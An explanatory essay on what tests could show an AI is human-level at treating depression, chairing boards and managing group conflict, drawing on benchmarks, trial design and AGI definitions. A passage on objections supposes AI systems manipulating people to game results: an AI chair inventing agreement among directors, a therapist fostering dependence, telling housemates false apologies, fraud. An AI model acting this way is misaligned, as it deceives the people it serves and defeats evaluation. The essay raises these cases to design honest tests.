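# What an AI would have to do to count as human-level in therapy, in the boardroom and in social life

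## The claim that AI has reached human level, and three tests of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of mental tasks people can do. Researchers have argued for decades about whether anyone could build one and how to tell if someone had. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived".

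Brockman's claim was softer than the slogan. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. When a reporter asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Huang had a commercial reason for enthusiasm, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (Daniel Sims, TechSpot) notes both this and that the announcement was Huang's second of the kind that year. In March he had added that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia.

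Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave Microsoft certain rights until OpenAI reached AGI, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of experts would verify any declaration that it had. Deni Ellis Béchard asked how the panel would decide in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Brockman told reporters that by the time of Astra's release, the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.

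The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) appeared a week after the release. The society, a research body with its own conference and journal, found that neither executive had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence. It added that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." It then compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. Some of the results are extraordinary, such as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. But for some of the older tests the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models, and no one had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities on the society's list.

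The society also pointed out that what a company's systems can do together is not evidence of what any one of them can do. In the same days, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger, unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra had formalised and verified it. A test therefore has to specify which system is being tested.

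Researchers disagreed about the claim. For *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, and to Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of the field, who thinks Astra still lacks a creative spark. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age in *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test. He may be right, but some tests could still provide strong evidence either way, and people have been proposing such tests since 1950.

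### Tests that go beyond exam answers

The oldest comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" and dropped it almost at once. If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the words, he argued, one would have to settle it with something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. (Leaving users to decide whether Astra is AGI comes rather close to the poll.)

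He replaced it with the imitation game, in which an interrogator questions two hidden players from a separate room. In Turing's opening version, the players are a man and a woman, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the version most people know, the hidden players are a machine and a human, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably tell them apart from their answers.

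OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, and the result barely made the news, as Scientific American noted. This was partly because few people still considered the Turing test the right one. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) had already collected critics' complaints that the test was too behavioural, too tied to language and too far from the physical world.

The coffee test, which addresses the last complaint, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, told *PC World* in 2007 that nobody would ever build a robot that could do this, and others turned his remark into a test, as recorded in *What is AGI?* (2013) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. Goertzel suggested a longer test, in which a robot would enrol at a university, take classes the way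 human students do and earn a degree.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the most demanding of these tests, the employment test. To pass, a machine must be able to do the wide range of jobs that people do for pay. Nilsson's lecture slides listed sample occupations including receptionist, computer programmer, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and meeting planner. WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) illustrated the test with an accountant, a construction worker and a marriage counsellor.

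An auditor can check an accountant's work against the books, and an inspector can check a builder's wall, but the only way to check a marriage counsellor's work is to look at the marriage. Two counsellors could say much the same things to two couples and get opposite results, and it might take months to find out. Nilsson's test covers such work but has no special procedure for judging it.

### Three tasks that depend on other people

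Three tests focus on this sort of work: curing a person's depression, running a board meeting, and handling the social dynamics of a group. None has official rules, but it is easy enough to outline what success would be.

In the first test, a person with depression talks to the AI, and some weeks later the depression has lifted because of those conversations. In the second, the AI chairs a two-hour board meeting of directors who have competing interests and have only partly read their papers. The meeting must produce decisions that the directors accept and the company carries out. In the third, the AI takes part in a group that shares a house, a project or a long-running chat, and in which two people have stopped speaking to each other. It must help the group get on with living or working together.

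In each case the result depends on how other people respond to what the AI says, and the AI cannot choose their response. A remark that gives one patient hope may strike another as glib. A chair who cuts off a rambling director may return the meeting to its agenda or make an enemy, depending on the director and on what happened at the last meeting.

No rules define success in these tasks. A chess game also depends on the opponent's replies, but its rules define a win, and a mathematics problem has a correct answer whoever reads it. A unanimous vote in twenty minutes may mean that the chair prepared the members well, or that nobody dared to speak. A group that has stopped quarrelling may have made peace, or its unhappiest member may have given up. Whoever designs the test must therefore first decide what to count and then defend the choice.

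The AI's effect is even harder to judge because lasting results take time to show. A patient can feel much better after the first session and be ill again within a month. A board's decision can fail three weeks later because the finance director declines to release the money. Meanwhile, the patient may start running or find a job, or the company may lose its largest customer, so the AI is only one possible cause of the eventual result.

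### Tools for measuring the result

Most evidence about what AI systems can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Two examples are FrontierMath and OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks on which Astra scored 72.6%. Benchmarks are quick and repeatable, and they allow direct comparison between models.

Their weakness is in inferring an ability from a score. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high score can establish strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself establish a new category of intelligence. The inference depends on what researchers call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

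Exams written for people are an especially risky way to test AI. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, explained that their designers assume everyone taking them has the basic features of human intelligence. A trainee therapist who passes a written exam on depression can presumably also notice that a patient is crying, so examiners have never needed to test for it. Preparation can also affect scores. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Adam Shepherd reported warnings from independent researchers and benchmark makers that Astra's record scores relied on heavy prompt optimisation, the careful tuning of the instructions a model receives.

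A benchmark also needs an answer key, or at least a scoring rule that people accept. When neither exists and other causes also affect the outcome, the randomised controlled trial used in medicine, which assigns people to treatments by chance, is the better tool.

Suppose 200 people with depression volunteer for a trial of an AI therapist. A computer randomly assigns 100 to the AI and 100 to a waiting list. The waiting list is the control group, which shows what would have happened without the AI. Everyone fills in a questionnaire that scores symptoms from 0 to 27, and both groups start with an average of 16. Eight weeks later the AI group averages 9.

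The AI gets credit for only three points of the seven-point fall, because the waiting-list group also dropped, to 12, with no treatment. People tend to sign up for help when they feel at their worst, and many then improve without it. A company with no control group would advertise all seven points. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the runners, the newly employed and the naturally resilient should be spread about evenly between them.

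Comparing the AI with a waiting list shows only whether it is better than nothing. To test whether it is as good as a therapist, the 100 people in the control group have to see therapists.

Is three points a lot? It depends on how widely the scores vary, and an effect size takes account of that. The usual version, written *d*, is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual scores typically lie from the average. (A close relative, *g*, includes a correction for small samples.) If the standard deviation here is 6 points, then

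*d* = (12 − 9) / 6 = 0.5

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group is now better off than about 69% of the control group. Dividing by the standard deviation also lets researchers compare trials that used different questionnaires, but it does not measure whether three points make a difference to a patient's life.

How far to trust an effect size depends on the number of cases. The margin of error on *d* is roughly twice √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. With 100 people in each group, the margin is about 0.28, so if the measured *d* is 0.5, the true effect plausibly lies between 0.2 and 0.8. In a trial of AI chairs with ten boards in each group, the same *d* would have a margin of about 0.9, and the plausible range would run from a moderate harm to a very large benefit. Counting each board's dozen directors separately would not help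 much, because directors in the same meeting share the same chair and the same quarrels. The sample size that matters is the number of boards, which are much harder to recruit than patients.

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment, so that their expectations do not affect the result. In a drug trial, the real pill and the dummy pill look alike. Turing's test also depends on the interrogator being blind. Blinding is harder when the treatment is a conversation. A patient who knows that the therapist is a machine may try less hard or confess more freely, and either reaction will affect the results. Researchers can at least blind the assessor, who interviews every patient at the end without knowing which group the patient was in. Questionnaires that patients fill in themselves lack this protection.

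A designer also has to separate task success from rated quality. Task success is whether the intended result came about, and rated quality is a judge's score for what the AI said or wrote, whatever happened afterwards. OpenAI's launch demonstrations for Astra, as Fried described them, included booking a tennis court and formatting a legal contract. The first task succeeds if the court is booked. A lawyer can review and approve the contract, but the parties may only learn years later whether it holds up in a dispute.

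In the three social tasks, ratings can stand in for results only if somebody has shown, for the task in question, that the replies judges like are also the ones that work. Ratings are tempting to rely on because they are easier to collect. A panel of therapists can read a hundred transcripts in a week and score each reply for empathy, and it is easy to hide from them which replies came from a machine. Finding out whether a hundred patients recovered takes months and costs much more. But ratings and results can disagree in either direction. A beautifully worded reply may do nothing for the patient, and people may carry out the decision made at a meeting even if it was chaired clumsily.

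## Whether success at social and organisational tasks should decide the question

Many researchers who measure progress towards AGI test underlying abilities such as memory, reasoning and attention, rather than relying on ratings or results. Their theory is that a system with all of these abilities could do whatever people do. A test designer therefore has to decide first whether to have the AI work as a therapist and count the patients who recover, or to test it for the abilities a therapist needs.

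The choice of definition can determine whether an AI counts as human-level before any testing starts. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to check the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on individual human mental abilities and under those based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was undetermined under economic definitions, because the evidence did not cover whether the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so other judges might reach different results for some of the definitions.

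### The case for results

People pay for results rather than for abilities such as a good working memory. A company appoints a chair to get decisions made, and a patient sees a therapist to get better. An exam can also miss most of what a job requires. An AI could get top marks in a law exam, which supplies all the facts, and still be useless with a nervous client who leaves out the embarrassing ones.

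*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) surveyed the field and found that several well-known definitions of AGI rest on this idea. OpenAI's charter, for example, reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could turn the money into $1 million within several months. Nilsson wanted to track progress with his employment test by measuring the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

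In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes two jobs in much more detail. One is to plan a hospital's dialysis ward as if nobody had ever built one. The other is to look after an elderly man in his own home for ten or twenty years, and Brooks wants the robot carer to do this as well as a person reasonably could in the same situation.

Much of the carer's work is physical, such as cooking and lifting, but the robot also has to deal with the family. When Rodney's daughter arrives, it might need to take her aside and explain that he is cranky because of a reaction to his medicine. To decide what to tell her, it has to keep track of who knows what, who ought to know it and whose information is out of date. A grandchild who was a baby when the robot arrived may be a doctor by the end, and the robot will have to speak to them as an adult.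 As Rodney declines, the robot may have to take instructions mainly from somebody else.

One morning the robot notices that Rodney's pyjamas are wet, and he asks it not to tell his children or his doctor. Brooks expects a robot with human-level intelligence to weigh the reasons for and against keeping the secret and be able to explain its decision, but he gives no rule for when it should keep it. An examiner could turn this into a written question, but it would leave out the years of acquaintance that help a good carer understand what such a request means from this particular man.

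Brooks's job also suggests measuring how long clients stay at home. People who can no longer get in and out of bed often have to move into managed care, and he thinks a robot could delay the move, perhaps for years. An evaluator could compare the clients of robots with those of human carers, but this would not measure how well their families got along.

Steve Newman's early 2025 essay *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argues that people forecast AI that can do everything humans do, although nobody in the field has bothered to describe what that is. Benchmarks cover whatever is easy to measure. Newman's partial list of non-physical jobs includes therapist, social worker, manager and chief executive.

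One of Newman's examples is planning a child's summer. The planner has to learn what the child likes, find out which camps have places, and fit the dates around friends, relatives and other carers. The planner also has to decide whom to ask, when to chase them for an answer and when to make an assumption. Newman's predictions about where AI would struggle are now old, but the example still shows how much negotiation an ordinary task can involve.

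Newman started with a list of jobs but found that it didn't help him predict which ones AI would be able to do. So he listed abilities instead, such as knowing when to push back in a negotiation and reconciling people's conflicting preferences.

### The case for abilities

Evaluators can test an AI on only a sample of the jobs people do. If they knew which abilities all those jobs depend on, they could test those abilities and predict how the AI would perform at the other jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) is the most explicit attempt to do this. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's.

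Their starting point is Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence that psychologists built by giving people many different mental tests and analysing which scores tend to go together. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten broad abilities from it:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
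- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each of the ten abilities tested is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. These models date from 2023 and 2025, so their scores do not show how the models of late 2026 would do.

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out specialised, economically valuable know-how because they want to measure human-level intelligence. They regard economic value as a poor guide to it, since the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent. An AI can therefore reach 100% without being able to treat depression or chair a meeting, which most well-educated adults can't do either.

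The item closest to the three social tests is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to other people and to understand that these may differ from one's own. It accounts for 2% of the total. In one sample question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy, and the system must say whether she is likely to know this. The correct answer is no. To earn the 2%, a system must reach human-level accuracy on two large sets of questions, scoring at least 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench. GPT-5 received the full 2%.

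Other interpersonal skills appear in different parts of the framework. Cognitive empathy comes under common sense, where a sample question is whether people would typically get mad on learning that someone had burned children for fun. Recognising emotion in faces comes under image captioning. One speed test involves picking out the angriest voice.

A system that failed every theory-of-mind question could still score 98%, but Hendrycks and colleagues would not call it AGI. They recommend publishing the whole profile because a total can hide a severe gap. The kind of question matters more than its small weight. The question about Mary's state of mind has a known answer, and Mary does not react to what the AI says about her. A patient who insists that she is fine may mean it or may hope that somebody will ask again, and the therapist's next remark will affect which she admits to.

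The memory tests may be more relevant to therapy than the theory-of-mind questions. In one, the AI must summarise its conversations with a user from a week earlier, which any therapist has to be able to do. Evaluators must turn off external tools for these tests because Hendrycks and colleagues think the tools disguise a weakness in the system's own memory. But a patient would hardly care whether her therapist remembered her divorce or looked it up in the notes.

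Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give social skill a bigger place in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. One of their ten faculties is social cognition, which they define as interpreting social information and responding appropriately in social situations. They propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks and seeing where each system falls in the range of human scores. They first have to build many of the tasks, because they found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for social cognition.

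Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some things that most people can do. That is a good reason to look for weaknesses, but a system with no known weakness may still fail. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that no list of abilities is ever complete and that separate abilities may not add up to general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues themselves warn that ability tests cannot replace trying out a system in the setting where it will work.

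### Matching abilities to jobs

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues took a middle position in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compared the abilities AI systems have with the abilities the work requires.

To profile the AI systems, Prunty and colleagues gathered about 19,500 questions from existing benchmarks and had two language models grade how much of each ability every question demanded, from 0 to 5. They used a statistical model to estimate how high a demand each system could meet from its right and wrong answers. They compare this to the high jump, where knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts. They began with 18 abilities, dropped two that the graders could not agree on, and merged the rest into eight, including social cognition.

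To profile the work, they surveyed 410 employees in six occupational areas. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities that mattered most. The suitability *S* of a system for an activity is an average of its ability levels in which the important abilities count for more:

log *S* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …

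Here each *c* is the system's level on one ability, on a logarithmic scale, and each *w* is that ability's share of the points. The six AI systems in the study averaged 4.08 for social cognition, 4.02 for language and 1.99 for planning. Suppose employees thought that calming an upset customer was 50% social cognition, 30% language and 20% planning. The average system would score 3.64. If they thought that chairing a meeting was 50% planning, 30% social cognition and 20% language, it would score 3.02. AI would look better suited to calming the customer than to chairing the meeting, but neither score is a probability of success.

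Social cognition was one of the systems' strongest abilities, along with language and factual knowledge. GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, did comparatively well on building rapport. These results are limited evidence that an AI could do a therapist's work, because the questions were not very socially demanding. Of those that required social cognition, about 92% required it only at level 1 or 2, and none at level 5. The questions were also mostly text, so the systems rarely had to read a face or notice a silence.

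Prunty and colleagues liken the method to an aptitude test, which can help an employer draw up a shortlist but does not replace a probationary period. For an AI therapist, the equivalent of that period would be a clinical trial.

### Testing intelligence in company

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that, in most tests of both kinds, researchers treat intelligence as a property of a single system and measure it while that system works alone. The critics want more tests in which an AI deals with other agents in a social environment. They suspect that some of the unexpected harms from AI systems arose because developers had tested the systems on tasks stripped of social context. They accept that tests in context may be harder to define precisely and their results harder to compare.

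Burnell and colleagues have since added social cognition to their list, but they treat it as a faculty of a single system. A good board meeting is partly the directors' achievement. If a quiet director speaks up at the right moment and saves the company from a bad acquisition, the chair deserves some of the credit for giving her room to speak, and no test of the chair alone would detect that contribution.

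The critics also question the common assumption that intelligence is just skill at reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who saw democracy as a way for people to bring their conflicts into the open and work out together what they want. A good chair sometimes has to tell the board that it is pursuing the wrong aim, and the best outcome for two housemates who have stopped speaking may be for one of them to move out. A test designer who fixes the desired result in advance will mark both as failures.

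Results tests have this problem as much as ability tests do. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want the people whom AI will affect to have a say in defining it. A designer could apply the same idea on a small scale by asking the housemates at the start what would count as an improvement, and at the end whether they still agree.

### Four objections to judging by results

Most adults cannot treat depression or chair a board either, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI has already arrived. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they hold that no individual human can do everything, and that critics who demand this of AI confuse general intelligence with superintelligence.

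Critics of these tests are right that failing one would not prove that a system lacked general intelligence. But some people chair boards for a living, so a company that says its AI can do the full range of human tasks is claiming that the AI can chair a board. The objection is also weaker for the third test, because most adults have had to get along with two people at home or at work who were not speaking to each other.

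Luck can also affect the results, but random assignment largely evens it out if there are enough cases. It is harder to correct for people's refusal to cooperate with an AI. If directors ignore the chair because it is a machine, the effect will not average out over a hundred boards.

Some of these obstacles clearly should not count against the AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises a proposal by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind to count a system's potential to do a job even if legal, ethical or safety concerns prevent its deployment. By that standard, a law against AI directors would not be evidence that an AI couldn't do the job. The directors' distrust is a harder case, because winning people's trust is part of a chair's job.

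Manipulation is a more serious problem, because an evaluator who looked only at results would pass an AI that manipulated people to get them. An AI therapist could lower its patients' symptom scores by making them want to please it. An AI chair could get a unanimous vote by falsely telling each director that the others had already agreed. The quickest way to reconcile two people in a divided household may be to tell each of them, falsely, that the other is sorry.

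In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite reports that chatbots such as Eugene Goostman similarly passed the Turing test by exploiting superficial conversational cues and the gullibility of non-expert judges. An AI could also pass Suleyman's test, which is to make a million dollars, by committing fraud. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that Morris and colleagues rejected that test because it might introduce alignment risks, the danger that an AI will pursue its goal in ways nobody wanted.

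Switching to ability tests would not help, because a con artist needs theory of mind at least as much as a counsellor does. Burnell and colleagues separate a system's abilities from its tendencies, such as how it treats people and how willing it is to take risks, and they largely leave tendencies out of their framework.

The better remedy is to make honest conduct part of the definition of success. One workable rule is that a method must still work if everyone affected can see it. A chair who telephones each director before the meeting passes if she would be content for the others to hear the calls, but one who invents an agreement fails. Auditors can find such lies in the transcripts, but flattery is harder to catch because every sentence may be true. Measuring patients' outcomes again after the conversations have stopped should help, because the benefit will probably fade if the AI has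 merely made a patient feel admired, and he may end up worse if it has made him dependent.

The remaining objection is that a good result need not show understanding. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen before. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite this experiment to argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They also describe a study in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources. The models and people often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hedge or withhold judgement while the models stayed confident.

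A patient who has recovered does not need her therapist to have understood her, but understanding matters more for the next patient, whose case may be unlike any in the trial. An AI that is confident on thin evidence could do well with typical patients and badly misjudge an unusual one. The trial's designer should therefore include unusual cases and check whether the AI recognises those it cannot handle. Ability tests need the same precaution, since Prunty and colleagues warn that a system can score well on theory of mind by matching patterns from similar questions in its training data.

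### What each approach would accept

None of the four objections is a good reason to judge an AI by its abilities instead of its results. Results should decide whether an AI can do this kind of work, with rules of conduct built into the test. Ability tests are still useful for choosing which systems to try and working out why one failed. The profile method has no pass mark, so the last column of the table gives what would justify a trial.

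| Test | Results, with rules of conduct | Abilities, as in Hendrycks and colleagues | Ability profile, as in Prunty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing depression | Patients recover at least as often as those of the human comparison group and stay well after the sessions end, without deception | Full marks on all ten abilities, including theory of mind and memory of earlier conversations; no patient has to recover | High levels on the abilities that experienced therapists consider most important |
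| Running a board meeting | Directors reach decisions that they accept and the company carries out, and the chair has misled nobody | The same full marks, including planning and working memory; no meeting has to take place | High levels on the abilities that experienced chairs consider most important |
| Handling a group | Members get on better months later by their own account, including the least powerful, and nobody has lied to them | The same full marks, including recognition of emotions; no group has to take part | High levels on the abilities that people who manage or mediate in groups consider most important |

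## Which humans the machine is compared with

A company that claims its AI can chair a board as well as a human has to specify which humans it means, because an AI could easily do better than a student who once ran a club committee and worse than a retired judge who has chaired four companies. Whoever designs the test has to decide which people to compare the AI with, how much training and preparation they get, whether they work alone or in a team, and what tools they may use.

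### From the typical person to the prizewinner

In 2023 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, used it to mean a system "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, which is a fairly low bar. He said that some people now wanted a bar so high that most humans would fail it, and that this showed how much progress AI had made.

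Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, replied that Legg had lowered the basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at arithmetic, because people expect a calculator to be right every time. The comparison works less well for a board chair, since no chair is always right and a company can only pick the best one available. But Marcus also wanted AGI to be at least as reliable as human intelligence, and that standard applies to chairs and therapists alike. An AI therapist that helps most patients slightly more than a human would, but occasionally does one of them serious harm, has not matched the human, so a designer should compare worst cases as well as averages.

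Legg's definition leaves open which people count as typical, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, point out, although Legg is one of them. Their scale, from Google DeepMind, has several bars:

| Level | Performance on most non-physical tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
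| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

From Competent upwards, the percentiles cover only people who have the skill in question. For example, an evaluator compares an AI's written English with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Todd gives the practical reason in *Do we already have AGI?*, which is that employers hire people who specialise in the job rather than people at random.

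In DeepMind's later framework, Burnell and colleagues, who again include Legg, propose a broader group: a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar choice with their well-educated adult. The sample suits Burnell and colleagues' tests of faculties such as attention and memory, which every adult has, but it is less suited to chairing a board, which most of the sample would never have done.

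The highest bar comes from a bet that Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and the two agreed that an AI able to do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would do eight by the end of 2027. They describe four of the tasks as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as pushing the limits of the most proficient humans. An AI that did all the ordinary and expert tasks would therefore still need to do two from the hardest group.

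Almost no human could pass. The list includes writing prize-standard books and screenplays, which the novelist Larry McMurtry did, winning a Pulitzer Prize for *Lonesome Dove* and sharing an Oscar for the screenplay of *Brokeback Mountain*. If he could also follow a new film, understand a new novel, write a good obituary and learn a video game, he could do six of the tasks. To pass, he would have needed two of the remaining four, which are writing legal briefs, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, making a Nobel-calibre discovery and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

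### Whether "human" names a fixed bar

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that human performance, which all these bars assume, is not a precise enough concept to use in a definition. People differ in ability, culture, upbringing, education and access to tools. There is no agreed list of tasks, way of combining abilities or limit on the resources people may use. Majumdar also denies that humans are general in any formal sense. They fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines, and are good at working out what a speaker means largely because they grew up among speakers.

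Majumdar concludes that a claim of AGI means nothing until it specifies the family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, the measure of performance and the budget. The budget covers computing power, memory, practice, time and outside tools. A system's overall score is then its average performance, weighted by how common each kind of task is:

*G* = *p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + …

A system's overall score is its average score on each kind of task, weighted by how common that kind is. Suppose an AI chair scores 90 in routine meetings and 40 in hostile ones. If one meeting in ten is hostile, its overall score is 85. If half are hostile, it is 65. Human chairs' scores would also change with the mix, perhaps by less, so the AI could score higher than them on one mix and lower on the other.

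One of Majumdar's theorems is that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its AGI status. If passing depends on the average score, this should affect only systems close to the pass mark. If one routine meeting in a hundred became hostile, the AI chair's average would fall by half a point.

The argument shows that "human-level" is incomplete but not meaningless. "Tall" is incomplete in the same way until someone adds "for a ten-year-old". Evaluators can complete "human-level" by specifying the group of people and the tasks, and some already do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, requires evaluators who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, what their qualifications were and how the evaluators recruited them.

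*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in choosing and interpreting AI experiments, describes its human comparison group in unusual detail. Its designers recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding agent as the systems tested, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting the results. The standard for the systems was the best human attempt at each task.

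A highly qualified group may not perform as well as its qualifications suggest. The evaluation group METR used skilled professionals for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On the two sets that supplied the longer tasks, only 286 of their 558 attempts succeeded. Assuming that human experts always succeed would therefore set the bar far too high. A designer has to measure the chosen group's performance on the actual task rather than infer it from qualifications.

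### One score at three percentiles

Two designers can describe their comparison groups perfectly and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose an AI scores 70 out of 100 on a test of chairing a board, where the score depends on what the board decides and whether the company carries it out. The human figures are also invented, and the percentiles assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison group | Average score | Standard deviation | AI's distance from the average | AI's percentile |
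|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40 | 15 | 2 standard deviations above | 98th |
| Experienced managers | 60 | 10 | 1 standard deviation above | 84th |
| Professional chairs | 75 | 10 | Half a standard deviation below | 31st |

The AI ran the same meetings in every row. Against all adults, it just misses the percentile required for Exceptional on DeepMind's scale; against managers, it reaches Competent; and against professional chairs, it falls below Competent. The scale counts only people with the skill, but someone still has to decide who has it. A manager who runs a weekly team meeting, for example, has some skill at chairing.

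The best rule is to compare the AI with the people who would otherwise do the job. For chairing a listed company's board, those are professional chairs. For treating depression, they are trained therapists, and their patients' recovery rates are the standard to meet. For settling a quarrel in a shared house, they are ordinary adults, since hardly anyone hires a mediator for that. In each case the median is a fairer standard than the top of the group, because half of the people who already do the work fall below the median. An AI at the 31st percentile of professional chairs may still be useful to a village charity, where the chair often gets the job because nobody else will take it, but the AI's maker could not claim that it does the full range of human work.

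Preparation matters almost as much as experience. An AI can read five years of minutes before the meeting starts, and a human chair who gets the same papers that morning will seem less capable than she is. The test's designer should therefore pay her to spend several days preparing, much as *TasteVal* paid its experts to study.

### Nobody is average at everything

A percentile describes one task. Across several tasks, even the average person can become someone who doesn't exist. Take three invented people and an AI, scored on the three social tests:

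| | Treating depression | Chairing a board | Handling a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Chair | 45 | 90 | 45 |
| Mediator | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Average of the three people | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| AI | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The AI beats the average on every test, which is roughly what Legg asked for, but it cannot fully replace any of the three people because each is far better than it at something. Requiring a score of 90 on all three tests because "humans can do it" is the opposite mistake, since a different person reaches 90 on each test and would fail the other two.

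The same thing happens with milder differences. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that scores above the human median on all ten of their faculties. Half of people are above the median on any one faculty, so if the ten were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above it on all of them. The real proportion is higher because mental abilities tend to go together. If scores on each faculty followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in eleven. A system that is above the median on every faculty can therefore have a more even profile than most of the people it is supposed to resemble.

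Puzzle benchmarks show how far a group can outdo its members. *ARCANA* (2026) tested 80 undergraduates on analogy puzzles. In the harder of two versions, 58% of their answers were right, but 93.5% of the puzzles were solved by at least two students. The gap is smaller when the individuals are very good. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who took the private test of an earlier puzzle benchmark scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle.

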